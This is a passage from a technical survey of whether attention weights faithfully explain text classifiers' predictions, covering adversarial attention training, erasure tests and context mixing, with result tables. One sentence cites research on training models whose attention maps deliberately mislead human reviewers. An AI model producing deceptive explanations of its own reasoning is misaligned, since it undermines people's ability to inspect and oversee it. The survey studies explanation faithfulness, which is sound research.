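| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
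| SST | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

All four adversaries perform about as well as the originals. Their predictions are also nearly as close to the originals' as those of the models that were free to keep the same attention, with TVD only 0.003 to 0.009 higher. So a trained attention layer can produce quite different weights for a whole dataset, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had said Jain and Wallace failed to show.

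#### Reading the curves

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with many values of $\lambda$ and plotted the average difference in predictions (TVD) against the average difference in attention (JSD). A curve that rises steeply from the start means that even a small change in attention changes the predictions, which supports attention as a faithful explanation. Most of the curves instead stayed flat and rose only near the end, which means the attention could change a lot with little effect on the predictions.

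On IMDb, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.001 increased the JSD from 0.04 to 0.62, while the TVD rose only from 0.011 to 0.022. At $\lambda = 0.005$ the JSD reached 0.691, almost the maximum of 0.693, which means the adversary put almost none of its attention where the original model had. Its F1 score was 0.888, only 0.014 below the original's.

The curve for Diabetes averages over two classes that behave differently. With the JSD at its maximum, the average TVD was only 0.067, but F1 had dropped from 0.775 to about 0.64. Four fifths of the test records have no diabetes code, so they dominate the average. When Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the classes separately, the curve for diabetic records rose early, unlike any of the other curves. Diabetic records were also the exception in the shuffling experiment.

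The attention weights that Jain and Wallace searched for separately for each text lie well below these curves, because they differ more from the original attention for the same change in predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier results "a considerable exaggeration" for that reason. But on IMDb, a single model's attention can differ nearly as much if its predictions are allowed to change slightly more.

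Small differences between the adversaries are unreliable. On SST, increasing $\lambda$ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 raised the JSD from 0.15 to 0.51, but a further increase to 0.000535 lowered the JSD to 0.42. Chance differences between training runs probably affect these results more than $\lambda$ does.

*Staying True to Your Word* raises two more objections. First, the adversary has to copy the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so it may learn the same patterns in the data and end up with similar attention. If so, the curves underestimate how much attention could vary among equally accurate models. Second, a high JSD doesn't show which words the attention moved to. An adversary that attends to "boring" instead of "dull" can score the same JSD as one that attends to "was", although "boring" is as sensible a reason for the prediction as "dull".

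Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang repeated the experiment in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* and included the news datasets. Attention changed most on AG News, with a JSD of 0.664 at a TVD of 0.009, as one might expect of a dataset that hardly requires attention. The method failed to produce attention far from the original for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Like the original models, the adversaries gave more attention to hidden states that were informative about the output, so they had not simply learned to ignore their attention layers.

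#### The adversaries as guides

Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the adversaries' weights to the word-by-word model. They used adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$, whose attention was further from the original than that of the adversaries in the table above.

| Dataset | JSD from original attention | F1 of the adversary | F1 of the word-by-word model it guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.503 |
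| Anemia | 0.576 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.623 | 0.815 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On SST and IMDb, these weights were much worse guides than equal weights, which gave scores of 0.812 and 0.863. Yet the IMDb adversary was as accurate as the original LSTM. The words it attends to carry little information about the review, so the evidence must reach the output through the hidden states at those positions. This makes the adversary's heat map useless to a reader, who sees only the words.

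Anemia is the exception: the adversary's weights worked as well there as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that many of these texts are positive, that positive medical records tend to contain a few indicative tokens, and that this adversary's attention stayed closer to the original. The difference in JSD is small, but in a long record, a little attention on the right token can be enough for the weights to work. If the original puts all its attention on one token and the adversary leaves 6 percent there, the JSD is 0.58, about the average for Anemia. In a record of 2,188 tokens, that token still gets about 130 times the attention it would get if the weights were uniform.

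### Why both sides can cite the results

Skeptics of attention as an explanation can cite the IMDb adversary, which makes nearly the same predictions with almost entirely different attention. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues also report training models whose attention maps mislead human reviewers.

A defender of attention can reply that these models needed a special loss. Ordinary training led to attention on useful words, and the alternatives mostly did not. Both arguments are sound, because the reply concerns what classifiers usually learn to do and the argument against attention concerns what a classifier could have done. The guide test gives some support for using attention to see which words tend to matter for a task, but less for using it to justify a single prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against a "one-size-fits-all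 stance" in a summary of their work in AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020).

Neither side can use the adversaries to show what the original classifier depended on. Each adversary's encoder and output layer were trained to work with its own attention, so the original might have failed if its attention had moved to the same positions. Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment is more informative about the original because it doesn't change the original's hidden states.

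### Turning the adversary into a score

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned adversarial training into a single number called AtteFa, short for attention faithfulness. This avoids having to choose $\lambda$ and interpret a curve. They divide the TVD and the JSD by their largest possible values so that both range from 0 to 1. The adversary minimizes the scaled TVD minus the scaled JSD, and the score is

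$$\text{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{\text{TVD}/0.5}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\ 1\right)$$

The maximum TVD is 0.5 here because the calculation includes only one of the two class probabilities. A score near 0 means the adversary moved its attention far away while barely changing the predictions. A score near 1 means the predictions changed as much as the attention did, relative to the maximum.

To check the score, Amini and Kosseim made artificial reviews of 50 to 100 tokens. Some tokens were positive or negative words matching the label, and the rest were the word "something". They expected attention to be more faithful when fewer tokens were informative, because an adversary would then have fewer other informative tokens to shift attention to. The table gives averages over nine runs.

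| Informative tokens in each text | AtteFa, word-by-word encoder | AtteFa, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 25 percent | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 50 percent | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 75 percent | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| All | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The scores mostly fall as expected, and they are far lower for the BiLSTM than for the word-by-word encoder. On the six real datasets, they range from 0.01 (AG News) to 0.12 (Anemia) for the BiLSTM, and from 0.19 (Anemia) to 0.44 (20 Newsgroups) for the word-by-word encoder. Amini and Kosseim conclude that attention is generally less faithful when the encoder mixes context into each word's representation.

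The scores around 0.5, however, are about what one gets when the adversary no longer imitates the original predictions, so they don't mean that attention is half faithful. In the individual runs with two, five or ten informative tokens, the word-by-word adversary had an F1 score of either 0 or 0.66, roughly the scores of a classifier that puts every text in the same class. On balanced data, such a classifier gets half the predictions wrong, so the scaled TVD is about 0.5. Training favors this outcome because it lowers the loss. Keeping the original predictions and attention gives a loss of 0, while moving the attention as far as possible and getting half the predictions wrong gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

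The average of 0.27 for texts with 25 percent informative tokens is misleading too. Four of the nine runs scored below 0.01 and the other five between 0.47 and 0.50. In the four low-scoring runs, the adversary found distant attention that preserved the predictions, so the other five failed to find attention that existed. The best run would be a better measure than the average, because one success is enough to show that the attention can move.

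Even with a perfect search, AtteFa would measure how easily training can produce different attention for a given design and dataset. The BiLSTM's score is only 0.03 when a text contains a single informative word, because a retrained encoder can make that word's information available at other positions. The original BiLSTM may still have relied on attending to the informative word. In that case, its heat map would correctly show what the prediction depended on, even though the score is close to zero.

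## Removing the most attended words and sentences

Serrano and Smith removed hidden states from the weighted sum in trained classifiers without retraining them, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new classifiers. If a heat map ranks the hidden states correctly, removing those with the highest weights should change the decision sooner than removing others.

### Erasing at the attention layer

For each text, Serrano and Smith

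1. ran the classifier and recorded its hidden states, attention weights and output,
2. set the weights of the chosen items to zero,
3. divided the other weights by their sum, so that they added up to 1 again, and
4. ran only the output layer again.

They measured the JSD between the two outputs and checked whether the model's top-ranked class had changed, which they call a *decision flip*.

Removing "dull" from "the film was dull" leaves weights of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, which become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after rescaling. The remaining words' pushes are still −0.5, −1 and −1, so the score rises from −2.20 to −0.90, and the probability of "positive" rises from 0.10 to 0.29. The decision is still "negative". Without rescaling, the probability would be 0.48, mainly because the summed vector would be so short. Serrano and Smith rescale because training included no vectors shortened in this way, so the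 output layer's response to them might be unrepresentative.

Rescaling the remaining weights gives the weights that softmax would produce if the removed item were absent and the other scores stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no attention layer computed is therefore weaker here than against Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights.

Passing this test is easier than explaining the whole model. The remaining hidden states don't change when one is removed, so the state at "was" may still contain information about "dull" after the state at "dull" is gone. Attention passes if it ranks the hidden states correctly, even if they no longer correspond to the words shown on the attention map. Serrano and Smith describe this as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

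### The classifiers

Serrano and Smith used one collection of questions sorted by topic and three collections of reviews sorted by rating.

| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 |
| IMDB (ratings) | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 |
| Amazon (ratings) | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 |
| Yelp (ratings) | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 |

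Serrano and Smith trained classifiers of two designs. The sentence-level design follows the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, which attends to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only its final attention layer, so they removed whole sentences. The word-level design has a single attention layer over all the words in the text.

Each design came in three versions, one with a recurrent encoder that processes the whole sequence, one with a convolutional encoder that combines each position with only its two nearest neighbours on each side, and one with no encoder. That makes 24 classifiers, 16 of them with an encoder.

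### Removing one item

Serrano and Smith first removed the item with the highest weight and compared the effect with that of removing a random other item. In the vast majority of texts, removing the top item changed the output more. Where it didn't, the two items usually had similar weights. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the top item had 0.4 more attention than the random one. The difference became clearly larger only when one item had nearly all the attention.

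The table shows how often each removal flipped the decision of the sentence-level classifiers with a recurrent encoder, as a percentage of texts.

| Dataset | Only the top sentence flips it | Only the random sentence flips it | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

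The weights are informative, since removing the top sentence changes the decision when removing the random one does not about three to nine times as often as the reverse. Yet the classifier usually reaches the same decision without the sentence it attended to most. This is striking for Amazon, where the average review has about four sentences, so the top one must have at least about a quarter of the attention.

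For word-level classifiers with a recurrent encoder, removing the most attended word flipped 8 to 15 percent of decisions, while removing a random word flipped about 1 percent or less. The difference is larger here because a random word in a long text receives almost no attention.

### Removing items in order

If removing the top item has no effect, the item may be unimportant, or the others may be able to replace it. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items from the top of the ranking until the decision flipped. Ideally, they would have compared the number removed with the size of the smallest set that flips the decision, but finding that set requires trying an exponential number of combinations. They compared attention with three other orders instead:

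- a random order,
- a gradient order, which ranks items by how strongly the predicted class's probability responds to a change in each attention weight, and
- a product order, which multiplies that gradient by the attention weight.

This gradient differs from the gradient importance in Jain and Wallace's experiments, which measures the response to a change in an input word. In a two-class classifier, it is proportional to the item's push towards the predicted class, and the product is proportional to the item's contribution to the score. Here is an invented five-sentence review that such a classifier labels "negative":

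| Sentence | Attention weight | Push towards "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The attention order removes sentence 1 and then sentence 2, which was evidence against the prediction. After four removals, the classifier still labels the review negative. The gradient order removes sentences 4, 3 and 1, and the product order removes 3, 1 and 4, so both flip the decision after three removals.

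With two classes and this kind of output layer, the product order always finds a smallest set, because the decision flips once the removed contributions add up to more than the total. Attention can't beat it, so losing to it says little. The gradient order is a more informative rival because it ignores the size of the weights. (With five or ten classes, neither order is sure to find the smallest set, and Serrano and Smith treat neither as a gold standard.)

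The attention order often flipped decisions after fewer removals than the random order, but it did worse than the gradient order. For each of the 16 classifiers with an encoder, the test texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. For ten of these classifiers, the gradient order needed fewer removals in over half of the test texts.

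#### The top of the ranking

Attention did better at picking a single item. The next table gives the percentage of the word-level classifiers' decisions that flip when only the top-ranked item is removed. Each cell lists the percentages for the attention, gradient and product rankings, in that order.

| Encoder | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.3 / 7.7 / 13.8 | 14.6 / 11.0 / 18.5 | 7.9 / 8.0 / 11.4 | 8.3 / 7.8 / 11.0 |
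| Convolutional | 7.2 / 13.6 / 20.4 | 17.5 / 17.0 / 27.2 | 8.1 / 17.4 / 35.4 | 12.9 / 12.5 / 21.7 |
| None | 6.5 / 4.8 / 21.2 | 27.9 / 11.4 / 36.8 | 27.3 / 19.9 / 39.7 | 15.5 / 7.4 / 28.6 |

In 14 of the 24 classifiers across both designs, removing the top item by attention flipped more decisions than removing the top item by gradient. The gradient order must therefore gain most of its advantage in texts where several items have to be removed to flip the decision.

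Unlike Kendall's tau, these figures also test the part of the ranking that readers of a heat map look at. With a convolutional encoder, at least 35 percent of Amazon reviews had a single position whose removal would flip the decision, but attention peaked on such a position in only 8 percent. In many reviews, then, a decisive position existed and the heat map highlighted a different one. With a recurrent encoder, even the product order found a decisive position in only 11 percent of Amazon reviews, so there may have been few for a heat map to highlight.

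### Deep into the small weights

Serrano and Smith warn that a heat map with one or two dark words can wrongly suggest that the decision depended on only those words, because softmax typically produces a few large weights followed by a long tail of small ones. Flipping the decision often required removing many of the items in that tail as well. In several of their plots, the median share of items removed to flip the decision, or even the lower quartile, is at or close to 1.

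They also measured how much of the original attention had been removed when the decision flipped. With the attention order, it was often a large share. With the gradient and product orders, it was smaller for most classifiers, often by 0.25 or more. This gap would be small if the orders differed only in how they ranked the tail, since tail items have little attention. The orders must therefore also rank items with substantial weights differently.

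Serrano and Smith infer that the highly weighted items were often not the reason for the decision, which goes slightly further than their test supports. Removing an item with 90 percent of the attention and rescaling multiplies every other weight by ten, so hidden states that supplied a tenth of the sum now supply all of it. If the decision changes only after many items are removed, the remaining states could have produced it by themselves, but as with shuffled weights, the test doesn't show that they did so originally.

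Some decisions can't flip until every item is removed. The output layer is linear, so if each hidden state alone would give the same class, any weighted average of them gives that class too. When a text kept its class down to the last item, Serrano and Smith removed that item too and gave the output layer a vector of zeros. The classifier assigns a class even to this vector, so a text already in that class may never flip. They excluded the texts that never flipped, so the results leave out some of the most stable decisions.

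### Recurrent, convolutional and no encoder

Among the word-level classifiers, decisions flipped after far fewer removals with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and after fewer still without an encoder. On Amazon without an encoder, at most 12.4 percent of reviews needed more than half their words removed to flip the decision, whatever the removal order. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was smaller for sentence-level classifiers, probably because a convolutional encoder that sees two neighbours on each side covers much of a text with only a few sentences.

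Serrano and Smith suggest that the recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. But the fact that decisions flip earlier without an encoder doesn't by itself show that attention is more faithful there. The random order also flipped most decisions sooner, which suggests that the decisions were more fragile. Accuracy on Amazon was also lower, at 50.2 percent compared with 56.6 for the recurrent version. Comparing the orders gives better evidence. Without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, although the product order often beat both.

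In these tests, information about a removed word can remain in other hidden states. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) prevents this by deleting the words from the text and running the whole classifier again. The table shows its results averaged over five datasets, including SST, IMDb and Anemia, and two formulas for the attention score.

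| Encoder | Flips after deleting the most attended word (%) | Share of words deleted before a flip, attention order | Share deleted, gradient order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (a transformer) | 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | 6.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 6.2 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Convolutional | 9.3 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Each word separately | 8.0 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Both orders still work worst with the encoders that mix in the most context. If information left in other states were the only problem, deleting the words should have removed much of this difference. Another likely cause is that both orders rank hidden states, and a state may be important because of a word other than the one at its position.

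### Several sufficient reasons

Redundancy in the text can explain some late flips. A question about sport may contain several sentences that each identify the topic, so the classifier can still answer correctly after the most attended one is removed. Serrano and Smith give this example, but they find the stability surprising in classifiers that typically attend to ten or fewer sentences.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) build explanations from sufficient reasons of this kind. They look for a minimal set of input features that would lead to the same decision even if all other features were missing. One sentence about sport could be such a set, although deleting it would not change the decision.

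Attention does moderately well at identifying the parts of the input that are enough to sustain a prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) kept only the highest-ranked 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the input and measured how much the model's confidence in its predicted class fell. In models other than transformers, the average loss across these levels and several text and image tasks was 0.105 for attention, 0.226 for a random ranking and 0.018 for attention multiplied by its gradient.

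Redundancy also can't explain why the gradient order flipped decisions with fewer removals than the attention order. If three sentences each suffice for a decision on their own, all three must be removed before it flips, whatever the order. An order that puts those three first will still need fewer removals than one that puts irrelevant sentences ahead of any of them.

Redundancy causes more trouble for tests that retrain the classifier after each removal. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a classifier relies only on "great", so a faithful ranking puts that word first. Once "great" is masked, a retrained classifier can learn to use the second sentence and perform just as well, so the faithful ranking appears to fail.

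Madsen and colleagues' remedy is to mask a tenth of the tokens, retrain the classifier, use it to rank the remaining tokens again, and repeat. They count a ranking as faithful if the retrained classifier performs worse than classifiers trained on randomly masked texts. On the Diabetes records, gradient rankings passed this test only when the tokens were ranked again after each retraining. Across eight datasets, no measure was consistently best, and faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Attention usually gave sparser explanations than the gradient methods, and Madsen and colleagues consider sparsity an advantage when measures are equally faithful.

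However, retraining means that each round tests a new classifier, so the result partly reflects how much information the masked words carry for the task rather than what the original classifier used. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the repeated ranking but avoids retraining by including masked texts in the model's original fine-tuning, so that the model can handle masked words during the test.

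### Words that count against the prediction

Serrano and Smith list several limits of their work. They studied only text classification, because almost any change might flip the output of a translation system or language model. They tested only the final attention layer and only the additive score. Their ranked-removal test counts an item as important if it supports the predicted class, although an item can also matter by supporting a different class.

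Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map shades a word the same way whether its hidden state supports the prediction or opposes it. Sun and Lu's analysis of training gives a reason to expect both kinds among the darkly shaded words, since words that push strongly in either direction tend to gain attention.

Liu and colleagues tested how often this misleads. They removed or masked the highest-weighted part of each input and checked whether the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. If confidence rose instead, they counted a *violation*, because the part had a positive weight but had suppressed the prediction. They averaged the results of deleting the part, setting its attention weight to zero and replacing it with a mask. The table gives the percentage of violations for restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

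| Score used for the explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × sign of its gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × size of its gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The missing sign is only part of the problem. On the two text datasets, multiplying the weights by the gradient's sign adds a direction without changing the top word, and this roughly halves the violations on Yelp. Multiplying by the gradient's size can change the top word but adds no direction. On AG News, this helps more than the sign does, so the word with the highest weight must often have been a poor choice.

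The violation rates probably exaggerate how often the top word opposes the prediction. When the test removes a word and rescales the remaining weights, a two-class classifier becomes more confident whenever that word supported the prediction less strongly than the weighted average. If every position in a review strongly supports "negative" and attention is highest at the one that supports it least, that word still counts as a violation. The test also counts any rise in confidence, however small. Across the models other than transformers, random scores produced violations in 43 percent of cases and attention in 31 percent. For transformers that answer questions about images, attention was hardly better than random, with 45 percent compared with 47 percent.

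Some violations are clear, though. One Yelp review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model predicts a negative rating. Attention gives both phrases positive weights, so "good service" appears on the map as a reason for the bad rating. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) shows a similar case from a small attention-based sentiment classifier. All seven explanations it compares give the word "questionable" a large weight, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input mark its contribution as negative. Of the seven, only the two attention maps rank "popular" highest.

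## How the encoder spreads each word's information across the text

An attention weight applies to a hidden state, and the encoder computes each hidden state from many words. This *context mixing* could explain why BiLSTM attention agrees less with other importance measures than a simple encoder's attention does, and why predictions often stay the same when researchers shuffle the weights or remove the top-ranked states. If mixing is the cause, attention should matter more in classifiers that mix less. Several groups have trained such classifiers to test this.

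### A two-word example

Suppose a review consists of the words "dull film". Let the vector for "film" be (1, 0), the vector for "dull" (0, 1) and the output vector $\theta$ (0, −4). Without an encoder, "film" has a push of 0 and "dull" a push of −4. Now let an encoder blend the words, so that each hidden state takes a share $m$ from the other word:

$$h_{\text{film}} = (1-m,\ m) \qquad h_{\text{dull}} = (m,\ 1-m)$$

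The attention weights are 0.9 for "dull" and 0.1 for "film" in every row of the table, and the last column shows the result of swapping them.

| Share from the other word | Push at "film" | Push at "dull" | Probability of "positive" | After swapping the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −3 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 0.45 | −1.8 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

In the last row, it hardly matters which state gets the attention. All the evidence still comes from the word "dull", but almost half of it is now in the state for "film".

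The states in the last row differ only a tenth as much as those in the first, but attention can peak just as sharply, because a query ten times as long produces the same gap between the scores. Training can lengthen the query to do this. Magnifying the difference in the output layer would do less to reduce the training loss, since both states already indicate a negative review.

### Measuring how alike the states are

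Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this likeness in trained LSTMs. Their measure, *conicity*, is the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean $\bar{h}$ of all the hidden states in the text:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. For $n$ perpendicular states of equal length it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the two-word example starts at 0.71. It then rises to 0.89 and then above 0.99. Unrelated states have much lower conicity in longer texts, and the values Mohankumar and colleagues calculated for random directions are close to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

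| Dataset | Conicity, random directions | Conicity, LSTM | Conicity, LSTM trained for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| IMDb | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Amazon | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Anemia | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

The ordinary LSTM's states are far more similar than they would be by chance, but they are not nearly identical. A conicity of 0.69 corresponds to an average angle of roughly 46 degrees from the mean. Conicity doesn't show whether the states differ along $\theta$, which could produce very different outputs, or only in directions that the output layer ignores, which would produce almost the same output. It also doesn't show that mixing made the states similar, because an encoder could also make them similar by adding the same constant vector to each one.

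Other measures trace where a state's information came from. Hidden Token Attribution, which *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) introduced, takes the gradient of one hidden state with respect to each input token and divides by the total, which gives every token a share between 0 and 1. For transformers, whose encoders consist of many layers that each contain attention, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) defines a *context-mixing ratio*:

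$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i \rVert}$$

The bars stand for the length of a vector. In models trained to fill in masked words, the ratio was considerably below 0.5, so each position mostly keeps its own information in a single attention step. But the mixing accumulates across layers. As a rough illustration, if each of 12 layers kept 80 percent of a position's own information and none of the rest came back, only 7 percent would remain after the last layer.

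This ratio leaves out the feed-forward network that follows attention in each transformer layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes it in a method called *Value Zeroing*, which removes one token's contribution to the weighted sum, leaves the attention weights unchanged, runs the rest of the layer and measures how far another token's vector has moved. Each test sentence has one word that determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does" for the masked verb, and only "pictures" shows which is correct. BERT chose correctly 96 percent of the time, so it must have used that word. Value Zeroing gave the deciding word a high score in every layer, while raw attention weights gave it a lower score than random scoring did.

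### Training the states to differ

To test whether similarity between hidden states is the cause, Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs with a loss that also penalized conicity. They also built an *orthogonal* LSTM, which removes from each new state its component along the sum of the earlier states. Both changes lowered conicity sharply. Shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of the modified models much more than those of the ordinary LSTM on several datasets, and removing hidden states in order of attention flipped their decisions much sooner.

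These are the accuracies in percent. The last column is for a model that reads each word separately.

| Dataset | LSTM | Trained for diversity | Orthogonal | Each word separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDb | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
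| Anemia | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 88.27 |

Diversity training mostly reduces performance only slightly, although it lost about 2.5 points on 20 Newsgroups and almost 5 on questions about CNN articles. On SST and IMDb, however, the diverse LSTM is no better than a model without context, so it may have become transparent largely by giving up the use of context. The results on Yelp, Amazon and Diabetes are more encouraging, because there the diverse LSTM kept most of the ordinary LSTM's advantage over the model without context. It must still use context to do that, so its attention weights still apply to words in context and not to words alone.

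Shuffling and erasure test the ranking of hidden states, but Mohankumar and colleagues also ran tests on the words themselves. For each classifier, they trained a second network to select a *rationale*, a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict almost as accurately. On IMDb, the share of attention on the rationale rose from 47 to 76 percent, even though the rationale shrank from 22 to 17 percent of the text. The result on Amazon was less clear. Attention on the rationale rose from 35 to 40 percent, but the rationale grew from 16 to 24 percent of the text, so it received less attention relative to its size. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose on all eight single-text datasets, for example from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

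Attention to punctuation was another sign of mixing. Punctuation marks made up 11 percent of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 29 percent of the ordinary LSTM's attention, perhaps because the states at those positions summarize the text before them. After diversity training, they received 3 percent. Annotators who compared the two models' heat maps for 200 Yelp reviews preferred the diverse model's map in 72 percent of cases. Their preference shows that its maps are more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful.

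### Tying each state to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder, in *Staying True to Your Word*, located the problem in the training objective. A classifier only has to get the label right, so nothing forces the state at "film" to retain anything about "film". They tried several ways of keeping the word in its state:

- *Concatenation* attaches the word's original vector $e_t$ to its hidden state.
- *Tying* adds a penalty on the squared distance between the two, $\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_t \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$, where $\delta$ sets its strength.
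- *Masked-word training* makes the encoder also predict words that the researchers have hidden.

Each cell below gives the F1 score in percent and then the change when they shuffled the trained weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / −5.0 | 83.7 / −4.7 | 83.5 / −18.0 | 82.8 / −15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 / −3.9 | 95.9 / −2.6 | 95.0 / −14.6 | 95.2 / −6.6 |
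| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / −14.1 | 91.3 / −28.2 | 91.4 / −43.2 | 91.5 / −66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 / −13.4 | 88.3 / −14.0 | 87.1 / −43.3 | 87.5 / −26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4 / −22.4 | 92.8 / −22.2 | 91.3 / −27.6 | 89.7 / −37.7 |

Tying lowers performance by at most 1.2 points and makes the prediction depend much more on where attention falls. Concatenation guarantees that every state contains its own word, yet it changed almost nothing except on 20 Newsgroups. Adding the word's vector to the state gave similar results, even though it produced the strongest statistical link between words and states on SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups. So the problem is probably that each state also carries evidence from other words, not that it lacks its own.

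Tutek and Šnajder measured that evidence more directly than conicity does. For each position, they computed the output layer's prediction if all the attention went there. In the ordinary AG News classifier, the average position gave a probability of 0.89, so almost any position was enough for a confident decision. Tying lowered this average to 0.62. It also lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST and from 0.63 to 0.53 on IMDb. Neutral words moved towards 0.5, where they favour neither class.

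Tutek and Šnajder's experiments with deeper encoders suggest the same thing. A BiLSTM with more layers has more opportunity to mix information between words, and on IMDb the loss from shuffling fell from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, while F1 stayed at about 88. With tying, the losses were 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points. They call these results far from conclusive, but the ordinary classifier shows the same pattern on SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups.

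### Adding a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the hidden states as they were. Their method, *task-scaling*, multiplies each attention weight by a number $r_t$ that depends only on which word stands at position $t$:

$$h_a = \sum_t a_t\, r_t\, h_t$$

In the simplest version, the model learns one value for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's vector by it and adds up the vector's entries to get $r_t$. "Dull" therefore has the same $r_t$ in every review. This version lost little accuracy. With additive attention and an LSTM, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.88 on IMDb and from 0.89 to 0.87 on Anemia, but rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on SST.

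The next table shows what happened when Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the text. It gives averages over five datasets and five encoders, for additive attention and the simplest version.

| Words ranked by | Flips after deleting the top word (%), without → with scaling | Share of words deleted before a flip, without → with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4 → 7.3 | 0.44 → 0.39 |
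| Gradient of the attention weight | 8.2 → 10.2 | 0.36 → 0.21 |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7 → 14.0 | 0.32 → 0.17 |

The word that attention ranked highest became slightly less decisive, so a heat map of the plain weights did not get better at picking out the most decisive word. The large gains were in the rankings that use gradients. This is expected because each state is now multiplied by $a_t r_t$, and the gradient with respect to $a_t$ includes the factor $r_t$ that a plain heat map leaves out.

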